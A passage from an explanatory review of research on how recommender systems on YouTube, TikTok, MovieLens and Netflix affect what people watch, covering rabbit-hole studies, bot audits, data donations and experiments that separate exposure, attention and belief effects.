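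The Nielsen records did not include the recommendations that people saw and ignored. Chen and colleagues collected these with a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. They recruited 1,181 Americans and followed them for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. They used earlier researchers' lists to help identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalised. The alternative group is broad, and the podcaster Joe Rogan accounted for 22% of the time people spent on it.

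Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. YouTube very rarely recommended either type of video beside other kinds, but often recommended them beside videos of the same type. When someone was watching an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations were for other alternative videos.

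Chen and colleagues then counted how often people fell down a "rabbit hole", which they defined by adding four conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
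| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is a small share, but 3% of people in less than six months could be a large number on a platform of YouTube's size. For extremist channels alone, the share of people was 1%.

The last two conditions exclude subscribers on the grounds that they have already shown they want the videos. But a person may have subscribed in 2018 because YouTube recommended the channel. The study would then count the effect of an old recommendation as a preference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have become radicalised before 2019, and they call their count a lower bound.

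The same problem affects the finding about attitudes. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more alternative and extremist videos in 2020. They held these attitudes before the viewing that the study recorded, but they may have formed them after earlier viewing on YouTube.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Panels record what people chose to watch, but not what the same people would have watched if they had simply followed the recommendations. Sock puppets do follow recommendations, but their viewing histories are usually artificial. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods.

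The researchers started with Nielsen's desktop records for 87,988 people between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these people, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the researchers sampled 24,871 sequences of 120 videos from their histories. They chose 125 sequences for the main experiment, 32 almost entirely centrist and 93 from the far-right group. The paper calls these sequences "focal users", although one person could supply more than one. Far-right sequences made up 1.12% of the full set, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two.

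For each sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60. This gave the recommender the same information about all four. One bot then watched the remaining 60. The other three chose their next 60 by fixed rules. One always took the top sidebar video, another picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the last picked at random from the first 15 homepage videos. Recommendations vary even for identical accounts, so the researchers ran each experiment up to three times.

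They then calculated

preference = y(user) − y(rule)

where y(user) is the partisan score of the videos watched by the bot that kept copying the person, and y(rule) is the score for a bot that followed recommendations. Suppose the person's last 60 videos had an average score of 0.20 and the "up next" bot's videos had an average of 0.12. The difference, 0.08, would count as the person's preference for more partisan videos than YouTube was recommending.

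The difference was positive on average for all three rules. In a regression that controlled for the number of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60, the baseline difference was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the random homepage choice. For scale, the standard deviation of video scores was 0.08. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in a viewer's history, so the recommendations tended to be more moderate than what the heaviest far-right viewers went on to watch.

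The results of Haroon and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, partisan accounts received recommendations that leaned their way, but less strongly than their past viewing did. The conclusions sound different because Haroon and colleagues emphasise that the recommendations leaned at all, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasise that they leaned less than past viewing.

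### How quickly YouTube forgets

A second experiment tested how recommendations change when a far-right viewer switches to a centrist viewer's videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then followed a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

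This suggests that system carry-over on YouTube fades once people change what they watch, at least in the sidebar. But a viewer at the study's minimum rate for inclusion, 140 desktop videos in 15 months, would take about three months to watch thirty videos. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment could not test whether carry-over also fades with time.

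People can get rid of unwanted recommendations faster if they know how. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had bots watch 40 videos on one topic. The topic never filled more than half of the homepage afterward, and clicking "Not interested" on such recommendations then removed 88% of them on average. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% did not know the button existed.

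These tests all measure how the system responds to a change in viewing. The researchers programmed the bots to switch to 30 moderate videos, but a person who has come to enjoy far-right videos may never make that switch.

### What the subtraction counts as preference

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. Their method supports a narrower claim, because it takes each person's viewing history as given.

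Two viewers could have identical records of 120 videos even though one has held far-right views since before YouTube existed, and the other had no interest in politics until YouTube recommended a series of far-right videos three years ago, and now searches for them. The bots would watch the same videos for both, receive the same kinds of recommendation and produce the same value for "preference". A value of 0.08 would correctly measure how much more partisan each person's viewing now is than the recommendations, but no one could tell from it that recommendations had created the second viewer's preference.

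The real person was also using YouTube with its recommendations throughout the 120 videos. Some of the last 60 may have come from the sidebar, and those choices still count towards the user's side of the subtraction. The method therefore compares a person who used recommendations selectively with bots that followed them by rule, rather than comparing YouTube with a version that has no recommender.

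That difference matters because people don't choose from recommendations at random. In Chen's study, 54% of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74% of the recommendations that people followed. A sidebar can therefore be more moderate on average than the viewer and still supply the extreme videos the viewer picks, an effect the random bots would mostly miss.

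The bots provide strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushed passive far-right viewers further right after 2019. They can't show how those viewers developed their tastes, and the viewing histories used come only from desktop computers. To study changes in people, researchers have to vary what real people see and then measure the effects on them.

### Four experiments with real viewers

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments on a website they built to look like YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024 for one experiment about gun control and three about the minimum wage. In the first three, people began with a video chosen for them and could then pick up to four more. After each video they saw four recommendations, which the researchers had taken from YouTube's network and rearranged. A "slanted" system offered three videos on the same side as the last one and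 one on the other side, while a "balanced" system offered two from each side.

People with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a video from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again immediately afterwards. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The average session lasted 23 minutes.

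The slanted system raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share by 12 points among conservatives. If people had chosen at random, their choices would have shifted toward their own side by about 12 points in both groups, so the change in the videos offered alone could explain the whole effect.

Opinions hardly moved. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale, and most comparisons between the two systems showed no significant difference. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where the slanted system moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. Even a shift of 0.04 would be modest, equivalent in the first experiment to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

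The experiments also provide a small test of whether watching a video changes what people choose from the same mix of recommendations. Under the balanced system, moderates always saw two liberal and two conservative recommendations, whichever side their first video was on. Those who had started with a conservative video were no more or less likely to choose liberal videos than those who had started with a liberal one. Under the slanted system, the first video affected later choices, but it also affected which videos were recommended. One video is very little exposure, but this is one of the few direct tests of preference in the research on YouTube.

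In the fourth experiment, which tested the rabbit hole, people watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. They couldn't choose the next video, which the researchers compare to autoplay or to YouTube Shorts, the platform's feed of short videos. The series that became more extreme had no detectable effect on opinions beyond that of the constant one. Among moderates, opinions depended somewhat on whether the series was liberal or conservative. The researchers had to build the increasingly extreme series artificially. When they analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended, the recommendations that followed extreme videos were slightly more moderate.

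These results make it unlikely that a single session of slanted recommendations on these two issues radicalises people in large numbers. They are less informative about years of use. Suppose each session shifted someone by 0.005, far too little for the experiments to detect. Ten sessions would add up to 0.05 if none of the effect faded, or to almost nothing if most of it faded within a day. The researchers surveyed people straight after the session, so the results don't show how much of an effect would last.

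Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. This is a serious gap, since Chen's study found that a very small group watches most of the extremist content. Opinions on gun control and the minimum wage may also be harder to change than opinions on a subject people have barely thought about. But the slanted system's recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's own, so the results are somewhat relevant to fears about the platform before 2019.

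Shorts needs separate study. People in the fourth experiment couldn't choose the next video, as on Shorts, but their feed wasn't personalised and didn't adapt to what they skipped, as the Shorts feed does. The audits by Haroon and by Hosseinmardi examined the homepage and the recommendations that appear with a longer video, so their findings may not apply to a feed in which people swipe from one short clip to the next.

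### Adding news to the feed

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the recommendations on YouTube itself. They recruited 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for four weeks. For one group, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks. The users didn't see these videos, but YouTube added them to their watch history. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a control group used YouTube as normal. The analysis covered the 1,188 people who watched enough videos.

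The hidden videos raised news from 8% to 16% of recommendations, and from 4.5% to 19% of the videos people watched. People were evidently willing to watch more news when YouTube offered it. The banners reminding them that news was worthwhile had no significant effect.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) restates the effect relative to the control group. News gained 12 percentage points as a share of the feed and 16 as a share of viewing, or about 1.36 points of viewing for each point of exposure. The paper's simulated users also engaged with more news when their feeds contained more of it. This supports the simulation as a model of how people respond to what they are shown, but it is not evidence about whether their tastes change.

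The fourth week of Yu's experiment does not clearly offer such evidence. After the hidden videos stopped, people in the first group still watched more news than the control group, though the gap had fallen from 16 percentage points to 7. But their recommendations still reflected the videos that had played in the background, and 19% of those recommendations were news. The two groups were choosing from different feeds, so the remaining gap could come entirely from system carry-over.

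In the last week, news made up about half as large a share of people's viewing as in the previous two weeks, even though YouTube was recommending slightly more of it. If anything, this drop is evidence against a large change in taste. But for most participants that week fell around Christmas or New Year, when people may be less interested in the news.

The news and political videos people watched also remained more one-sided than the ones recommended to them. Before the experiment, the videos recommended to conservatives had an average slant of +0.25 on the Twitter-based scale, while the ones they watched averaged +0.56. By the final week, the averages had fallen to +0.16 and +0.30. More balanced recommendations led to more balanced viewing, but people still chose among them according to their politics.

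Surveys at the end of the third week found no effect of watching more news on political participation, beliefs about true and false claims, hostility between parties or support for democratic norms. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because, although the researchers assigned the hidden videos at random, they tested attitudes by comparing people who watched different amounts of news, and people partly chose how much they watched. The surveys also came after only two weeks of extra news, and the researchers note that media effects build up over time.

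## How TikTok's feed responds to what an account watches

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, plays one short video at a time, and the viewer either watches it or swipes to the next. On YouTube's homepage, a viewer chooses from a page of thumbnails. Exposure and consumption are harder to separate on TikTok because everything in the feed starts playing, and the viewer's main choice is how long to watch.

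Watch time is also TikTok's main source of information about what people like. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts TikTok with services on which new users begin by choosing friends or accounts to follow. On those services, someone who tires of a topic can unfollow the accounts that post about it. Unfollowing does little on TikTok, because most videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) analysed the viewing histories of 107 people. For three-quarters of them, fewer than 15% of the videos came from accounts they followed.

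TikTok also collects these signals very quickly. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), 100 people saw an average of 332 videos a day, and about half of the videos played for less than a tenth of their length. At that rate, it takes less than half a day to see 140 videos, the number that Hosseinmardi and colleagues required over 15 months on YouTube.

### Three kinds of drift

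Personalisation drift is a gradual change in the mix of content that a system recommends to one account. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, measured three kinds:

- Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match the account's interests.
- Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between a divisive topic and a neutral one, when the account watches both.
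- Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of a divisive topic.

Preference-aligned drift is a feed's shift toward what the account watches. A feed shows only this kind of drift if, for example, an account that watches cooking and politics gets equally more of both, and the political videos stay evenly split between left and right.

The researchers created 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States. They chose four divisive topics (the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics) and one neutral topic, cooking. Each account began by searching for its assigned topics, watching at least 25 matching videos to the end, and liking and bookmarking them. After a day's wait, it spent about an hour a day on the For You page. In September 2025, 64 accounts did this for 15 days, and in January 2026 another four did it for nine. Together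 they saw more than 80,000 different videos.

A language model, GPT-4.1, controlled what each account watched. It classified each video's topic and stance from the description, any on-screen text and a transcript of the sound. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two. On videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time.

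Half of the 64 accounts started by watching equal numbers of cooking videos and videos on a divisive topic. Videos on these two topics soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the divisive topic after three days made little difference.

The other 32 accounts searched only for their divisive topic, but they also watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared later. Their feeds varied widely by topic.

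| Topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on the topic over 15 days | Cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Came to dominate the feed |
| Vaccines | 126 | Over half the feed, but only towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Dominated after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Steady at about a quarter of the feed |

The paper's appendix gives lower totals (3, 121, 472 and 3,010), but the topics come in the same order.

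Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok's feed has a neutralising effect on topics that attract misinformation. Hashtag popularity can't fully explain the differences between topics. The most common vaccine hashtags had a count of about 22 million and the political ones about 31 million, but the politics accounts received 40 times as many videos on their topic as the vaccine accounts did. The flat-earth hashtags had a count of only 0.6 million, yet the flat-earth accounts also received more videos on their topic than the vaccine accounts. TikTok may be limiting some subjects on purpose. When the researchers tested search phrases, TikTok often responded to those about climate change with a notice that the topic was unavailable.

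The accounts' own behaviour probably contributed too. In Kaplan's study, a new account that skipped everything still received 17 cooking videos among its first 200. An account that likes both cooking and climate videos will therefore see far more cooking at first and send far more signals about it. The feed then offers more cooking, which the account also likes. This could turn a moderate difference in supply into a feed that shows almost only cooking, even if TikTok did nothing to suppress climate videos. Accounts that skipped cooking would help to test this explanation, but the audit included them only for US politics.

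The audit found little drift in stance. Accounts that started with videos from one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, and the balance didn't shift over the 15 days. Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines in that time, too few to measure drift reliably.

The four accounts from January 2026 watched and liked both sides of US politics equally. Their feeds leaned left and moved further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (only left-leaning videos) to +1 (only right-leaning videos). If the scale is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the political videos. This is a small change in four accounts over nine days, and the researchers note that US events at the time may have caused it.

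### Repeating an audit

An audit of TikTok's feed may soon be out of date. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier studies of what influences the For You page (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The work took about nine person-months. One study's code was missing essential parts, and the link to another's no longer worked. One earlier set of bots had followed a sports event that was long over. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the items in the feed. TikTok banned five of the new bots towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there.

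In a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman, following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, but when the audit was repeated, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect. In the repeat, playing a video four times had a strong effect, while playing it twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of 10%, down from 35% in the earlier audit. A difference between two individual accounts is therefore weak evidence of any effect, and audits need several accounts in each condition.

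However, TikTok's ranking may not have changed as much as this suggests. Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' records from TikTok and found nearly complete watch histories, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. If the recommender never received those signals, the experiment could not measure their effect. Pecher's accounts also used the website, so their likes may have counted for less than their viewing.

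Location's influence also appears huge or moderate depending on how similarity is measured. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, most feeds from different countries were only about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. On a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

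### Telling TikTok to stop

About two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, so Kaplan and colleagues ran their audit in the phone app. They also cloned accounts by recording the data that the app sent to TikTok as one account watched videos, then sending equivalent data from new accounts to give them the same viewing history. They could then have the clones behave differently and attribute any difference in their feeds beyond chance to that behaviour.

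The accounts first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Within 200 videos, cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In a test with cooking, some cloned accounts then kept watching cooking videos, some skipped them, and others marked them "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the "Not interested" button. The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos. To find the button, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

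Skipping videos on a topic still left it in about one video in six, which may help explain why some users feel that skipping does nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a 35-year-old woman who credits TikTok with helping her get an ADHD diagnosis but now can't get rid of the ADHD videos, even though she scrolls past them. The feed seems not to have adjusted to a change in what she wanted. The report draws on a *Washington Post* analysis of nearly 900 users' histories, which found that mental health videos were "stickier" than many other topics.

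Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens when an account stops rejecting a topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing "Not interested", one clone went back to watching the topic while its twin kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the first clone received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
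|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These figures show that "Not interested" isn't a permanent block, which matters to someone trying to stay away from gambling. They don't show that the old interest still affected TikTok's recommendations, because a new account that watches cooking videos also gets more of them, as happened at the start of the experiment. To detect system carry-over, the researchers would have had to compare the relapsing accounts with new ones that began watching at the same moment.

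### Why the political audits disagree

The largest audit of TikTok's political videos found a tilt in the opposite direction to Pecher's. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The accounts first watched either Democratic or Republican videos, then received more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. The researchers' commentary, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did, and that most of this content attacked Democrats.

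The 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* reports that the difference remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, so popularity alone does not seem to explain it. The researchers acknowledge that the supply of partisan videos was uneven and that some of this imbalance carried over into their experiment.

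The two audits also measured different things. Pecher found a left-leaning tilt in accounts that watched both sides, while each of Ibrahim's accounts started with one side. Pecher's eight one-sided accounts showed no significant difference between left and right, but a test with so few accounts could easily fail to detect a gap as large as the one Ibrahim found. The starting videos differed too, because all of Pecher's political search phrases were about Donald Trump. Pecher's "left-leaning" accounts therefore watched criticism of Trump and may never have searched for videos in favour of Democrats.

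The two audits' results may differ mainly because of timing. In 2024 a Democrat was president and the extra videos mainly attacked Democrats, while in January 2026 Trump was president and the feed leaned against him. Criticism of whoever is in power may do well on TikTok. Neither audit tested this idea, but it would explain both results without any fixed political bias in the ranking.

In their election audit, *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used about 200 accounts in 2024 to study how much news and politics reached accounts with different interests.

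### What people's own histories show

According to NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?*, among real users in 2024, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see Trump videos. Damon McCoy, whose research project supplied the data, called it a big question how much of this difference came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted.

Such studies use data that TikTok users donate. The file TikTok gives a user lists the videos they have seen, usually over the past six months, and when each one started. It doesn't record how long the person watched, so researchers estimate this from the gap before the next video. If one video starts at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, they assume 12 seconds of viewing. A long gap probably means the person put the phone down, so Yang and colleagues set a limit of 181 seconds on gaps.

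Few people complete the data donation process. Yang's team surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, of whom 430 signed up and 107 provided usable data. The team accepted only histories with at least 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who quit TikTok after a month.

People who stay on TikTok tend to watch more of it over time. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises a *Washington Post* study of 800 American users. Light users' daily viewing rose from 32 minutes to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. If the study classed people as light users because they watched unusually little in the first few days, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

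In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) also found that time on the app and the rate of liking rose. But most people watched only 30–50% of videos to the end, and this share did not grow. People might be expected to finish more videos if the feed were matching their tastes better, or if their tastes were moving towards the feed. Either change could still be happening, though, because TikTok may keep trying out new subjects or may start serving longer videos.

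Masood and colleagues looked at whether people's interests narrowed. They used a model to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 groups by how the videos looked and sounded. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on five groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the median person's top five groups took up 21% of viewing time. Some of this contrast would appear even if neither feeds nor tastes changed, because chance partly determines which five groups are biggest each day. Still, people don't seem to have steadily narrowed their viewing to one subject.

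Over the same months, the feed showed people videos with fewer and fewer likes, and they spent more time watching. Masood and colleagues think the recommendations were becoming more closely tailored to each person. It is equally possible that people were developing more unusual tastes and the feed was adapting to them.

The histories also suggest that liking a video doesn't immediately bring more like it, contrary to a common belief. The ten videos after a like were less similar to the liked video than the ten before it, so people seem to like a video after a run of similar ones. Likes may still have a slower effect. In Mosnar's audit, liking increased the share of matching videos only after about 1,000 videos, or roughly three days of viewing at the average rate in Masood's study.

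Heavy use seems to have more to do with how often people open the app than with how much they enjoy each video. Yang and colleagues adapted a questionnaire on Facebook addiction and classed 27% of the people they surveyed as highly likely to be addicted to TikTok, including anyone who called themselves addicted. Among the donors, this group watched for an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for the group least likely to be addicted. Both groups had sessions of about eight to nine minutes, but the high-likelihood group came back every four to five hours on average, compared with every nine for the other group. The two groups finished and liked about the same share of videos. This looks more like habit than a stronger taste for what TikTok shows, but the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone as their use grew. People who were lonely or slept badly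 might have used the app this way from the start.

Donated watch histories can't show whether TikTok's feed changes what users want because, like a platform's own logs, they don't record what a person would choose now if she were shown her old feed again.

### What a bot cannot show

Bots avoid part of this problem because their behaviour is fixed. Pecher's accounts applied the same rule throughout, so any drift in their feeds must have come from TikTok, including its response to what they had already watched. But GPT-4.1 checked only whether a video was about cooking. A person who had seen several hundred cooking videos might be sick of them, or might have started to cook. Someone who had watched dozens of flat-earth videos might begin to believe them, or find them funny and then dull. Each of these changes would affect what the person watched next, which would in turn change the feed. Because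 a scripted account has no tastes to change, drift in its feed is evidence only about exposure. The same is true of the counterfactual bots on YouTube, even though they start from a real person's history.

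## How recommendations change choices through attention and beliefs

Unlike a scripted account, a real viewer can respond to a recommendation in two immediate ways. The recommendation may draw her attention to something she would otherwise have missed, or it may change her beliefs about how much she would enjoy it. If Ruth's app puts a curry recipe at the top of her feed, she may watch it just because it comes first. If the app also labels it "picked for you", she may expect to like it more than she otherwise would.

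### A place at the top

In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues isolated the effect of position using screenshots of r/popular, the page of trending posts that Reddit shows to logged-out visitors. They showed 585 American Reddit users three screenshots of ten posts each, and asked them to choose one to three posts from each screenshot that they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that the same post could appear first for one person and fifth or tenth for another.

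Participants chose the top post about 36% of the time and posts in the bottom half about 23% of the time. In a model that also accounted for the post and each person's interests, the odds of choosing a post were about two-thirds higher at the top than in the bottom half. That is more than the 40% increase when a post matched a topic the person had named as an interest.

A post's position had no detectable effect on how relevant, misleading or well made people thought it was, and only 4.6% of them named position as a reason for their choices. They seem to have noticed the top posts more without thinking better of them. But all ten posts were already popular, so people had little reason to take ninth place as a sign of poor quality. They might infer more about a post from a high position in a personalised feed.

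### Posters and predictions on MovieLens

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on MovieLens to separate the effect of coming across a film from the effect of having it recommended. MovieLens is a non-commercial site where people rate films and get suggestions but can't watch films. The main analysis covered 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

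For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film in each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. This let them compare films that the same person was about equally likely to enjoy.

When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation sets. For each film they hadn't seen, they said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The survey didn't show the system's prediction. Users then went to the homepage, which showed eight "top picks", all drawn from the recommendation set, with their predicted ratings.

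The results below cover groups in which at least one film appeared in a survey or among the top picks. The stricter measure of viewing uses dates and earlier answers to exclude films people had watched before the experiment.

| Set of films | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, any new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

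On the stricter measure, exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added a further 1.8. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control set, but in the regression they are in addition to the effect of exposure. When the comparison included only films that the survey had selected in the same way, the estimated extra effect of recommendation was 1.2 points. Exposure looks much more important when any new rating counts as viewing, but some of those ratings were probably for old viewings, because the survey asked people to rate films they had already seen.

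Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by giving people information. Users' beliefs about a film predicted whether they watched it. Each extra star in a user's expected rating was associated with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the chance of watching, and moving from complete certainty to complete uncertainty was associated with a fall of about 3 points.

The direct evidence that recommendations changed those beliefs is weaker. On average, recommendations had no significant effect on users' certainty or on the gap between their expected ratings and the system's predictions. But for the films users were least sure about, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating about 0.055 stars closer to the prediction. Based on the associations above, changes of that size would raise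 viewing by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The true change in beliefs may have been larger. The researchers could measure beliefs a second time only for films that users still hadn't watched, and users convinced by a recommendation may already have watched the film.

Recommended films also had practical advantages. A top pick could stay on the homepage over several visits, while the survey showed a poster only briefly. Users could click on a top pick to see its trailer, cast and synopsis, but not on a poster in the survey. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while exposure alone had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation has a much larger effect than a brief look at a poster, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from beliefs rather than repetition and convenience.

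*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a procedure for asking users what they expect of items they haven't tried. Any other platform with a recommender could use this procedure to collect the same kind of evidence.

### What recommendations add at Netflix

Netflix users can watch a recommended title immediately. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much the recommendations add to viewing, using 35 days of data from early 2025. The data covered about two million Americans, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. In the study's model, each person picks the most valuable option each day, which may be to watch nothing. The value of a title is

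value = fit with the person's tastes + recommendation bonus + random element

The model infers a person's tastes from what they have watched so far. The bonus for a recommended title depends on the title and its place on the homepage, and includes effects on both attention and beliefs. A version of the model in which recommendations only brought titles to people's attention performed worse, which fits the MovieLens results.

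Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so the researchers needed cases in which similar people got different recommendations. Netflix's system creates such cases by trying out some recommendations at random. To check the model, the researchers also ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, changing how often certain kinds of title appeared. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated at 0.86 with the actual shifts.

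The study then asks why someone who gets a recommendation is more likely to watch the title than an average person who doesn't. Suppose a recommendation would raise an average user's chance of watching a documentary from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a documentary fan's chance from 2% to 5.8%. If Netflix recommends it to the fan, the difference to explain is 5.7 percentage points (5.8 − 0.1). It has three parts:

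- Selection accounts for 1.9 points, because the fan was more likely to watch anyway (2 − 0.1).
- Exposure accounts for 0.2 points, the gain from recommending the film to an average user (0.3 − 0.1).
- Targeting accounts for 3.6 points, the additional gain from recommending it to the fan instead (3.8 − 0.2).

Across real recommendations, selection made up 51.3% of the difference, targeting 41.9% and exposure 6.8%, so about half of the difference reflects tastes people already had before the recommendation. The targeting share also depends on those tastes. The model gives a title the same bonus for every user, but that bonus adds more percentage points to the chance of watching for someone already inclined to watch, such as a fan.

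Zielnicki and colleagues also simulated how simpler recommenders would affect engagement on Netflix, defined as the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Engagement would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, an older method that predicts tastes from patterns in who watched what. It would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Most viewing would continue even with random recommendations, partly because people could still search for titles and resume unfinished ones.

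These losses come from simulations, not live tests of the simpler systems. The researchers think the real losses would probably be larger, because people would come to trust a worse recommender less. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix, and the company paid the sixth as a contractor.

The study can't show whether Netflix changes people's tastes. Its model allows a person's estimated tastes to shift with each title watched, but doesn't separate viewing that changes tastes from viewing that reveals them. Like the YouTube bots that copied real viewers, the study starts from viewing histories that earlier recommendations helped create.

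### Ratings that follow the prediction

Recommendations can also affect what people say about things they have already seen. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people's ratings moved towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. In the MovieLens experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations had little effect on expected ratings, but they asked about films people hadn't seen, and their survey didn't show the prediction. A prediction may influence people more while they are looking at it than on their next visit.

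In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The system's rating still acted as an anchor, pulling their ratings towards it, so forgetting can't easily explain the effect. The pull grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the system's rating. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, from ERIM, a Dutch management research institute, reports that recommendations in the same line of research also changed how much people were willing to pay for items.

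A viewer who gives a programme four stars instead of three after seeing the system's rating may have enjoyed it more because she expected it to be good. She may have been unsure how good it was and treated the system's rating as evidence. Or she may have enjoyed it just as much as she would have anyway and changed only her answer, because she took the rating as a hint about whether "quite good" means three stars or four.

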